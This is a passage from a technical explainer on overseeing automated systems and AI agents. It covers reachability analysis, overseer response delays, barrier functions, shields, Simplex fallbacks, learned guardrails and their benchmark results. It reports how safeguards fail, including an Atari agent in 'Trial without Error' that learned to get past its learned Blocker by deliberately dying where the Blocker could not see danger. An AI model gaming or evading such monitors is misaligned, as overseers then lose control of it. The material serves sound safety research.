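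If the calculation assumes no limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. If the assumed limit is too low, a vehicle that brakes harder than expected can cause a crash that the calculation had ruled out. Any guarantee from reachability analysis holds only while the world stays within the assumed limits.

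### Adding the time people take

So far the fallback has started at once. When a person has to respond, the agent stays in control for the response time, and only then does the fallback begin. The calculation has to assume the worst about the agent while the person is responding, and the best available action afterwards. Writing *ρ* for the response time:

*V*ᵨ(*s*) = min over the agent's behaviour during *ρ* of min{ smallest margin during *ρ*, *V*(state after *ρ*) }

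The states where *V*ᵨ is zero or more form the delay-adjusted safe set. A system that starts in this set stays out of the failure set during the response time and is still recoverable at the end, whatever the agent does within its assumed limits. The delay-adjusted set lies inside the ordinary safe set and shrinks as overseers take longer to respond. An alarm has to sound before the system leaves the delay-adjusted set.

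The calculation combines forward and backward reachability analysis. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) defines the forward reachable set as all the states a system could be in after a given time. An overseer has enough time to intervene if the agent can't cause a failure during the overseer's response time and no state in the forward reachable set at the end of that time is in the unrecoverable set.

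Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this approach to work out how far a car must stay behind another. They assume that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time and then brakes. If the obstacle in front isn't moving, their formula becomes:

distance needed = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*)

where *v* is the speed, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the braking rate. Take the earlier case of the car at 20 m/s on a dry road, 100 m from the obstacle, with a response time of 2 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s². It could travel 44 m before the brakes come on, and by then it would be doing 24 m/s and need another 57.6 m to stop. That makes 101.6 m, so it is already too late to guarantee that the car will stop. In the worst case it would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. A forecast that assumed a constant speed would have put the distance at 80 m, leaving the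 overseer 1 second to spare.

The gap between the two calculations grows with the response time:

| Response time | Distance needed at constant speed | Distance needed if the car may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 60 m | 69.4 m |
| 2 s | 80 m | 101.6 m |
| 3 s | 100 m | 136.6 m |
| 4 s | 120 m | 174.4 m |

At constant speed, each extra second of delay adds 20 m to the distance needed to stop. If the car may accelerate, the fourth second adds almost 38 m, because the car can travel further during the delay and then has more speed to lose. Limits on the agent's behaviour therefore help a slow overseer more than a quick one.

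*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of this model, explains that a rule that allowed no response time would be impossible to follow, because no car or driver reacts instantly. During the response time, the rule limits only the rear car's acceleration. Human oversight of an agent has the same structure, since the agent may do anything within its permissions until the overseer's command takes effect.

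In the shopping-cart run, an overseer who could take over instantly had until just before the third removal to intervene. If the agent makes one more removal before the overseer's command takes effect, the overseer must start responding before the second removal. If they wait longer, the third removal might be the $14.47 item, as it was in this run.

If the agent makes two more removals during the delay, even an intervention begun with the full cart is too late to guarantee success. The agent might remove the $14.47 and $16.99 items, and then the lowest total anyone can reach is $57.95. An overseer that slow can't reliably supervise this agent while it runs, so the agent would have to wait for approval.

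In the payments example, limiting the agent's behaviour gives overseers more time to respond. Assume again that the company can stop the agent but not cancel its payments, so it can afford six payments but not seven. If stopping the agent takes half an hour and it can submit four payments in that time, someone must start responding right after the second payment at the latest. If the company limits the agent to one payment every half hour, they can wait until after the fifth.

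Delay can make a response wrong as well as late. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) examined an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend. To allow for delay, the analysis assumed that the pilot might be following any advice from the previous few seconds, and computed every position the aircraft could then reach. With a three-second delay, the analysis could no longer guarantee safety.

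In one failure, the aircraft starts slightly below another and the system advises the pilot to descend. Before reacting to this advice, the pilot climbs above the other aircraft, and the system switches its advice to climbing. The pilot then starts following the old advice and descends towards the other aircraft. The two-phase calculation rules this out by assuming that the fallback suits the system's state when the fallback starts. That assumption may not hold if an overseer chooses a response based on a two-minute-old view of an agent's work.

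The calculations also take time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) sets aside a fixed time for them, predicts every state the system could reach in that time, and starts the safety check from that set. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system continues with the last plan it found to be safe or carries out a failsafe manoeuvre.

### Why exact computation is limited to small systems

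The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is to divide each variable into steps and calculate the value at every combination, updating each point repeatedly while working back through time. With 100 steps per variable, each extra variable multiplies the work by 100, and a finer grid raises that factor. The braking car has two variables, so it needs 10,000 points. A car that can also steer, described by its position in two directions and its heading, needs a million. Six variables need a trillion points, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and ten variables need 100 million times as many.

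Step-by-step problems grow in a similar way. Seven items can form 128 carts, including the empty one, and each extra item doubles that number, so 50 items can form about a quadrillion. The cart problem has a shortcut because the best plan is always to remove the most expensive items left. Many advances in reachability analysis come from finding similar shortcuts in larger systems.

Wang and colleagues describe the grid method as brute force. It takes more computation than the alternatives, but it handles almost any dynamics and is exact up to the spacing of the grid. The results are computed in advance and stored in a table, so a moving car only has to look up its state. A table covering many cars at once would be far too big, so they computed one for two cars and applied it to each neighbour separately. But a car that can avoid each of its neighbours may be unable to avoid all of them together,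 as in the boxed-in car example.

Decomposition splits a system into parts with fewer variables. If ten variables separated into five independent pairs, the grids would need 50,000 points in total instead of 100 quintillion. Real systems rarely separate this completely, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes methods that work when the parts share some variables and controls. Researchers used these methods to compute reachable sets for six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

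For systems with a suitable structure, decomposition gives an exact result. For others, researchers can treat some of the missing variables as disturbances. The calculation then overestimates the danger, so the guarantee still holds, but the alarm sounds earlier than necessary.

Linear systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the state variables and inputs, allow faster, specialized methods. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) computes inner and outer approximations of reachable sets. An outer approximation of the unrecoverable set contains all of it and perhaps some safe states, so an overseer can rely on it. An inner approximation may leave out states from which failure is unavoidable.

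Some methods replace the grid with a neural network. The best known, DeepReach, trains the network to give the value for any state and time. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that training samples random states, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. The output is the margin plus a correction multiplied by the time left in the period, so at the final time the correction is zero and the value is exact. Training then gradually extends the solution backward from there.

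By 2026, these methods could handle problems far too large for a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 variables. With only 10 steps per variable, a grid for 80 variables would need 10⁸⁰ points. The method goes back to a step-by-step recursion and trains the network on one stretch of time after another, starting from the end. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends neural methods to systems with no simple formula for the best control and the worst disturbance. It finds both numerically during training.

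Using a neural network loses the guarantee, however. *ConDR* (2026) points out that these methods recover the exact value function only as the error in the equation goes to zero everywhere, which training on a sample of states can't ensure. The dangerous mistake is a false negative, where the network rates an unrecoverable state as safe, so *ConDR* looks for approximations that err on the cautious side.

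Errors also tend to matter most where they are hardest to remove. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates the value by random sampling instead of on a grid, found its largest errors near part of the boundary of the unrecoverable set, where the value changes most steeply. A value that is 5 m too high makes no difference to a car with 200 m to spare, but at the boundary it makes the alarm a quarter of a second late for a car at 20 m/s. A low average error across all states is therefore weak evidence that the alarm will sound in time.

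If engineers know that the error is never more than 5 m, they can restore the guarantee by starting the fallback when the estimated value falls to 5 m instead of zero. Without such a bound, they can still add a buffer and test it, but they can't prove that it is big enough. Instead of mapping every state in advance, they can also have the system check as it runs whether a fallback would still work from its current state.

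## Runtime safeguards that act when the margin runs out

A runtime safeguard pairs this kind of check with an automatic response that starts while the fallback can still succeed. Some safeguards need a full model of the system, some need a rough one, and some need only a limit someone has chosen.

### Searching for the last moment to brake

The Safety Shell, the design for automated cars by Hanselaar and colleagues, finds its last safe intervention time by trial and error. Ten times a second, it compares the path the car plans to follow with an escape path, which in their tests was emergency braking along the same route. The search has four steps:

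1. Predict the risk along the planned path and find the first time at which it exceeds a threshold. If it never does, the car needs no intervention.
2. Pick a trial time before that point, and build a combined path that follows the plan until the trial time and then switches to the escape path.
3. Compute the risk at every step of the combined path.
4. Repeat with other trial times, and keep the latest one for which the risk stays below the threshold throughout.

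If no trial time works, the last safe intervention time is zero and the car should already be braking. The risk at each step is the sum of each harmful event's probability multiplied by its severity. The severity of a collision rises with the predicted impact speed.

Here is the search for the braking car at 20 m/s, 100 m from an obstacle, if we count any collision as too much risk.

| Trial time | Distance covered before braking | Total distance when stopped | Result |
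|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 40 m | 60 m to spare |
| 2 s | 40 m | 80 m | 20 m to spare |
| 3 s | 60 m | 100 m | Stops just in time |
| 3.1 s | 62 m | 102 m | Hits the obstacle |

The answer is again 3 seconds, but the search needs only one plan, one escape path and a way to predict where they lead, rather than a value function for every possible state. This means it also works for a car swerving round a parked lorry.

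The result is the time remaining if the car follows its plan and other road users move as predicted, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee. Like reachability analysis, the search must also look far enough ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s that looks only 3 seconds ahead would have to brake the instant it detected an obstacle.

A car can't brake for a pedestrian its software has missed. The Safety Shell therefore runs two or three driving systems side by side, each with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planner, and tests every plan against every picture. In the simulations, a plan counted as safe if at least 1.9 seconds remained before the last safe intervention time. Emergency braking began at 0.4 seconds, which left the brakes some time to respond. Between those limits, the car could switch to another driving system.

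In one simulated run, the first system placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second placed them at the kerb. Based on the second system's placement, the first system's plan would become too risky after 1.8 seconds, and the last moment to intervene safely was 1.6 seconds away. The designers had set the second system to take over when 1.5 seconds remained, so the car kept to the first plan for one more check. The first system didn't correct its mistake, and a tenth of a second later the second system took over and continued the journey without emergency braking. Waiting allows time for a false alarm to clear, but a gentler response has to start earlier. At 20 m/s, a system that brakes at a comfortable 3.5 m/s² must take over about 1.6 seconds before the last moment for braking at 8 m/s².

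Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. They introduced faults such as a missed pedestrian, a wrong prediction or a detected pedestrian who wasn't there.

| Design | Collisions with a fault in one system | Collisions with the same perception or prediction fault in two systems | Journeys completed despite a ghost pedestrian in the lane |
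|---|---|---|---|
| One driving system, no check | 78–100% | 78–100% | Not tested |
| Separate monitor that triggers braking | 0% | 72–100% | 0% |
| Planner that avoids anything either system detects | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two monitors that enforce safe following distances | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell with two systems | 0% | 72–100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell with three systems | 0% | 0% | 100% |

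The Safety Shell's main advantage was that it finished more journeys. When the ghost pedestrian appeared, both designs that failed to finish braked at 8 m/s², while the Safety Shell needed only 0.2 m/s². But when two systems shared a fault, the two-system Safety Shell crashed as often as the simple monitor. Calculating the last safe moment accurately did not help when both systems' views of the road were wrong, and only the designs with a third, unaffected view avoided every collision.

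The simulation guaranteed that the third system didn't share the fault, but real driving systems might all miss the same pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how much two systems' blind spots overlap. They also set the risk threshold to match the experimenter's sense of unreasonable risk, so another team could reasonably get different intervention times from the same predictions.

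### Limiting the agent gradually

Emergency braking leaves the agent alone until late and then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* instead tightens the limits on the agent as its margin shrinks. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function *h* that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. In every state, at least one available control must satisfy this inequality:

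*ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The simplest choice is *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive number. *h* can fall quickly far inside the safe set, where it is large, but it must not fall at the boundary, where it is zero, so the system can't cross.

For the braking car, *h* can be the value function, which at 20 m/s falls by 20 m every second, plus 4 m for each m/s² of acceleration. If *u* is the acceleration, the inequality becomes:

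−20 − 4*u* ≥ −*γh*, or *u* ≤ (*γh* − 20)/4

The table gives the highest acceleration this allows at 20 m/s, with negative numbers for braking. The car can't accelerate at more than 2 m/s², so higher figures don't restrict it.

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Limit if *γ* = 0.5 per second | Limit if *γ* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | None | None |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | None |
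| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | None |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A *safety filter* applies the limit by finding the closest command to the agent's that satisfies the inequality, measured by squared difference. If the agent commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the car is 60 m from the obstacle, the filter with *γ* = 0.5 makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s², while the filter with *γ* = 2 lets the command through.

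The value of *γ* sets how early the filter intervenes. A car holding a steady speed reaches the filter's limit 1/*γ* seconds before its last safe moment. That is 2 seconds for the cautious filter and half a second for the other. Both filters keep the car out of the unrecoverable set if the model is right.

The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set if *h* never falls at the set's boundary. Some later methods required *h* not to fall anywhere in the safe set, which would mean the car had to brake fully even a kilometre from the obstacle. The inequality above is much less restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, then that set has a function that satisfies the inequality.

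Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part. The distance to the obstacle doesn't work because pressing the brake doesn't immediately change how fast that distance shrinks, so the filter has nothing to adjust. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) uses an extended safe set for cases in which the original *h* isn't a barrier function.

The basic filter also assumes that the controls have no limits. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s² when the calculation assumed 5. At the boundary, *h* then falls by 4 m every second even under full braking, and the car will crash. Calculating *h* for brakes weaker than the real ones prevents this. It also gives the car spare braking power to return to the safe set if noise or a small modelling error pushes it out.

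### Shields for agents that act in steps

When an agent chooses between separate actions, a shield can list the safe ones in advance. To build one, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start with an *abstraction*, a simplified model that must allow for everything the real environment might do. They then treat safety as a game in which the agent tries to avoid failure and the environment tries to cause it. Solving the game gives the *winning region*, the safe set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in that region.

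Suppose a robot is driving down a slope along a row of squares towards a cliff. Its speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares a turn, and it can change by at most 1 each turn. If the robot is moving, the slope may also roll it one extra square. The robot falls if it moves more squares than are left before the cliff.

To solve the game, we start with every state in which the robot hasn't fallen and remove those where no choice is certain to prevent a fall this turn. A robot at speed 2 can slow to 1 but may still move 2 squares, so it needs at least 2 squares left. A robot at speed 3 can slow to 2 but may still move 3 squares, so it needs at least 3. This removes five states. We then repeat the process, treating the removed states as failures too. A robot at speed 3 with 3 or 4 squares left may end the turn at speed 2 with 0 or 1 left, which the first round removed, so the second round removes these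 two states. A third round removes nothing, so the remaining states are the winning region.

The shield then needs only a short table.

| Speed the robot chooses | Most squares it could move | Squares it needs afterwards | Squares it needs before moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

When a robot is at speed 2 with 8 squares left, the shield lets it slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up. Speeding up would leave it at least 4 squares at the end of the turn, but that might not be enough to stop in. If the slope rolled it every time, it would have 4 squares left, then 1, and then fall, even if it slowed down as fast as it could.

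A shield built in the same way from the shopping assistant's safe carts would have blocked its third removal.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since another 6 litres could flow in before it can close. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states, built on an abstraction of the tank. The abstraction leaves out how the energy use of the tank's heater depends on the water level, which is unknown. The agent can learn to save energy by trial and error while the shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry.

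This division of work is the main attraction of shields. The safety model can be much simpler than the agent or the world it acts in, and the shield treats the agent as a black box. The shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a failure, so it interferes as little as the abstraction allows.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the abstraction is accurate. If water flows in at 3 litres a second, faster than the abstraction allows, the tank can overflow even though the shield has worked as designed. In the game, Alshiekh and colleagues count any such departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, since no shield can guarantee anything about events that its model rules out.

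A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. The second method also works with an agent that has finished training. During training, the agent can receive a penalty for each action the shield replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the agent's final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

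### Shields for uncertain results and late information

Blocking every action that could go wrong may leave an agent unable to do its job. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shielding for games and for Markov decision processes, where each action has a known probability of leading to each result. A shield can use these probabilities to block an action when the chance of failure is too high, rather than whenever failure is possible.

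Suppose the slope has a 10% chance of rolling the robot on each turn, independent of other turns. If the robot with 8 squares left speeds up and then slows down as fast as it can, it falls only if the slope rolls it three times in a row. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so a shield that limits the chance of falling to 1% would allow it to speed up.

But limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling on each of a thousand occasions, the probability of at least one fall is about 63%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also correct only if the rolls are independent. If the slope is wet one day in ten and the robot always rolls on wet days, the chance of a fall is one in ten.

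A shield may also have to decide whether to allow an action before it receives the agent's latest position. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that work from an old position and the actions taken since. They allow an action only if it is safe from every position the agent could now be in.

In the cliff example, suppose the robot had 7 squares left at the latest report and has since moved at speed 2. It now has either 4 or 5 left. It needs 5 to keep that speed, so the shield must slow the robot down, even though it may have enough room.

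Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a driving program they had made more reckless. In one test, two cars approached a junction with no traffic lights, and the shield had to prevent a collision whatever the other driver did. The abstraction overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking. It divided each car's distance into steps of 2 m and its speed into steps of 1 m/s, which produced over a million states.

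The shields avoided a collision in every test, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. Longer delays made the car brake earlier. They also made the shield switch on and off more often, because it kept guarding against bad behaviour that then didn't happen. Computing the junction shield took 13 seconds for a half-second delay and 167 seconds for a 1.5-second delay. That is practical if engineers do it once in advance, but they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed.

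In another test, with pedestrians near a crossing, the game sometimes reached states where the shield had no safe action available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attributed this to errors from rounding positions and speeds to the nearest step. The car never broke the safety rule in these runs, but the proof didn't cover those states.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Replacing single actions is hard if nobody can say which ones are safe. A simpler approach is to have a second, trusted controller take over completely. The *Simplex* architecture, which engineers have used in aircraft and robots, works this way. An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system most of the time, with a simpler controller as backup. The backup is slower or less efficient but has been proved safe. A decision module checks the system at regular intervals and switches between the two.

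*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns this design into a programming framework for robots. Its decision module switches to the trusted controller if any sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within the next two checking periods. The module looks two periods ahead because it won't check again for one period, and the trusted controller, which runs on its own timetable, may then take up to another period to issue its first command.

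Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, with a check every half second. Its value is 20 m. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 2 m/s², and the value falls to 5.65 m after half a second and −9.4 m after a full second.

A test that looks half a second ahead finds a positive value and lets the advanced controller continue. The next check detects the danger and switches to the trusted controller, but if that controller takes another half second to start braking, a crash is unavoidable by the time it does. A test that looks a full second ahead switches at the first check. The trusted controller then starts braking within half a second, with at least 5.65 m to spare.

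The module uses the same test to decide when to switch back. SOTER returns control to the advanced controller only once the system is far enough inside the safe set that no commands could take it out within two periods. Without this condition, control might keep switching back and forth. The proof requires knowing which commands the advanced controller could issue, but not how it chooses them.

The calculation can be simple. To protect a drone's battery, Desai and colleagues added the most charge the drone could use in two periods to the charge it would need to land from its maximum height. If the battery held less than that total, the trusted controller landed the drone.

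Tests of the SOTER framework used a drone patrolling a simulated city. On one course, the advanced controller took 10 seconds alone but could crash, the trusted controller took 24 seconds, and SOTER's combination of the two took 14. In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the trusted controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times.

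The drone also crashed 34 times. In every case, the decision module had switched in time, but the computer's operating system didn't run the trusted controller soon enough. The mathematical proof was sound, but it assumed the controller would run on time. If the 109 successes don't include these cases, the safeguard failed in 34 of 143 emergencies, or about 24%. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would have prevented the crashes. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. The test was also easier than real flight, with no wind and only fixed obstacles whose positions the system knew in advance.

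Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with a similar safeguard, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has passed out, which no alarm could do. The system is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately. If it interrupted these manoeuvres, it would be a nuisance, and pilots might switch it off.

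### Training a program to copy a person's interventions

All these safeguards need someone to describe danger in a form a computer can use. A person who can't write that description may still recognise danger on sight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn from such a person's decisions. One of the researchers watched an agent learn to play an Atari video game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these decisions, called the Blocker, took over.

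They tried three games, each with its own definition of a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

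Road Runner was harder. An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat the easy first level and score more points. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger there, probably because that position looked unlike the others.

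The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, compared with one per 200 without oversight, but deaths did not stop entirely. An agent that gains from getting past a safeguard will in effect search for its weaknesses, so a low failure rate early in training is weak evidence of a low rate later.

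Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone could replace the Blocker. The agents caused fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent periodically forgot that entering the forbidden zone was bad and had to learn it again.

The cost of this method is mostly the time people spend watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

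In Pong, this took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The time was short because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. Training a Blocker this way takes longer when the agent is already safer. If an agent attempted the catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, someone would have to watch it for about 110 days to collect 120 examples.

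The experiment was also easier than most real oversight because the researchers slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. The person had to recognise immediate danger but not plan ahead. Losing a point in Pong would have been a harder test, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the agent misses the ball.

Later work has tried to reduce the person's role further. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that training methods for physical robots generally still rely on an operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the first and also decides when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort, but would have to notice when both agents had made a mistake.

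### Limits that need no model

For many systems, nobody has a model good enough for a barrier function or a shield, or the hours to train a Blocker. Manheim compares three kinds of limit for learning systems. A provable safety envelope, such as the following-distance rule for cars, guarantees safety but requires the designers to understand fully how the system moves. A circuit breaker requires no such understanding, and a dynamic safety envelope requires some. People and monitoring programs adjust the dynamic envelope's limits as conditions change.

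Circuit breakers need few resources and act quickly, but the limit that trips them may have little to do with how the harm happens. Suppose the company with the payments agent stops it whenever it submits more than five payments in an hour. An agent that wrongly submits one payment an hour from 09:00 to 16:00 never trips the breaker, but its eight payments leave the company short of money for wages. The breaker would also stop an agent that correctly paid six invoices in its first hour, although the account can cover six. Manheim makes the same point about stock exchanges, where limits on price movements haven't eliminated the artificial price swings that trading algorithms set off.

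A limit calculated from the failure it is meant to prevent gives much more assurance. If the company allows six payments a day and nothing else can draw on the account, the balance can't fall below $40,000. This limit is a small shield, and it works because the company knows the opening balance, the size of each payment and every way money can leave. A breaker is most useful when facts like these are unknown, but without them nobody can say how much harm it will let through.

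A dynamic envelope lets people use knowledge that changes from day to day. Each morning, the company's treasurer could limit the number of payments based on the balance and the bills due, and the bank's software could enforce that limit all day. The treasurer would need a few minutes rather than split-second reactions. But if an unexpected $15,000 debit arrived at noon, the limit would be too high until someone changed it.

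Manheim suggests having software watch for signs that a limit is out of date. He imagines a program that bans social media accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from new posts. An attacker could write posts that teach it to ban innocent people. A second program could look for sudden changes in the pattern of posts, then stop the first program or keep it from learning from the new posts until a person had reviewed them. The limits could also require a person's approval before the program suspends certain kinds of account. A regulator or industry body could set these limits instead of the company running the system.

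This arrangement gives up proof of safety, and Manheim describes it as a stopgap. An attacker who changes the posts slowly enough may never trigger the review. Manheim knew of no system that worked this way when he proposed the idea in 2018, so he had no data on how often a person would adjust the limits in time.

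## Learning the limits of recovery from data

Nobody has usable equations for an online shop operated by a language model, or for a tower of wooden blocks about to topple. Engineers can still use data to estimate which situations are recoverable. The data may come from a simulator, where a program can fail thousands of times without doing harm, or from records of people and robots at work.

### Safe sets inside a model's representation

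Reachability analysis starts from a system's state, but a program that works from text or camera images does not receive that state directly. A guardrail for a car might receive only a paragraph describing the car's heading and the nearest obstacles. A neural network called an encoder turns this input into a long list of numbers, the *latent state*, which summarises the situation.

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed checking safety on latent states. In their example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food, and the latent state summarises the conversation. Telling the child to fetch a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safeguard that looks ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

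Pandya and colleagues define the *latent safe set* as:

Ω = { *z*₀ : some policy keeps *D*(*z*ₜ) out of the failure set at every *t* ≥ 0 }

Here *z*ₜ is the latent state at time *t*, and *D* is a decoder that translates it into a state of the world. The policy chooses its actions using only latent states, but failure still means an outcome in the world, such as a crash or an empty bank account.

One latent state may fit several states of the world. If the paragraph about the car leaves out its speed, the same words could describe a car that can stop in time and one that can't. Pandya and colleagues assume the decoder gives a single best estimate, but note that a stricter version would require every state that fits the description to be outside the failure set.

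*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, a filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows an unsafe one. More training of the filter can't help because the information that distinguishes the two states never reaches it. Designers have to change the encoder instead. They can add safety labels to its training, or train a separate encoder on safety labels and run it beside the original.

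### The discounted safety recursion

In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, the latent state had about 380,000 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program learns a function *Q*(*z*, *a*), which estimates the smallest future margin if the agent takes action *a* in latent state *z* and the best fallback follows.

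The function *Q* defines both the monitor and the fallback. The monitor looks up *Q* for the action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*.

After each trial, the program updates its estimate using a discounted version of the safety recursion:

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) ℓ(*s*′) + *γ* min{ ℓ(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }

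Here *s*′ and *z*′ are the world state and latent state after the action, ℓ is the margin, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If *γ* were 1, the first term would be zero, leaving the ordinary recursion.

Without discounting, repeated updates may never correct a wrong initial estimate. Suppose a car is parked 10 m from an obstacle and will stay there, but the program starts with an estimated value of −5 m. The undiscounted recursion takes the smaller of 10 and −5, so the estimate stays at −5 after every update. With *γ* = 0.99, the first update gives 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.85, and later updates gradually raise the estimate toward the correct value of 10.

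However, discounting can hide a distant failure. Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, when it becomes −1. If the failure is *n* steps away, the discounted estimate is 1 − 2*γ*ⁿ⁻¹, which is negative only when the failure is close enough.

| *γ* | Furthest unavoidable failure that gives a negative estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away |

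With *γ* = 0.99, an agent still looks safe when it is already certain to fail 100 steps later. Raising *γ* to 0.999 gives earlier warnings but slows learning, because each round of updates may remove as little as 0.1% of the error instead of 1%. For agents that take hundreds of steps, engineers should check that *γ* is high enough for warnings to arrive while overseers can still prevent the failure.

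### A learned guardrail in three simulated tasks

Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail, ReGuard, by training Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They tested it in three simulations.

| Task | What the model controlled | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steering left, right or straight ahead, based on a written description of the scene | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |
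| Shopping | Which items to remove from a cart | A total over $50 at checkout |
| Driver assistance | Written advice to a simulated driver | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |

The driving experiments compared ReGuard with a "privileged" guardrail that received the car's true position and heading, and with five general-purpose language models used as guardrails without extra training. Two further fallbacks learned to judge one action at a time, one from the privileged guardrail's choices and the other from a language model's predictions of whether each action would keep the car safe.

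The last two columns of the table compare each monitor's assessment of an action with whether its own fallback then kept the car safe.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Recoverable actions it allowed | Unrecoverable actions it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| One action at a time, privileged teacher | 81.9% | 16.2% | Not measured | Not measured |
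| One action at a time, language-model teacher | 44.4% | 55.6% | Not measured | Not measured |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

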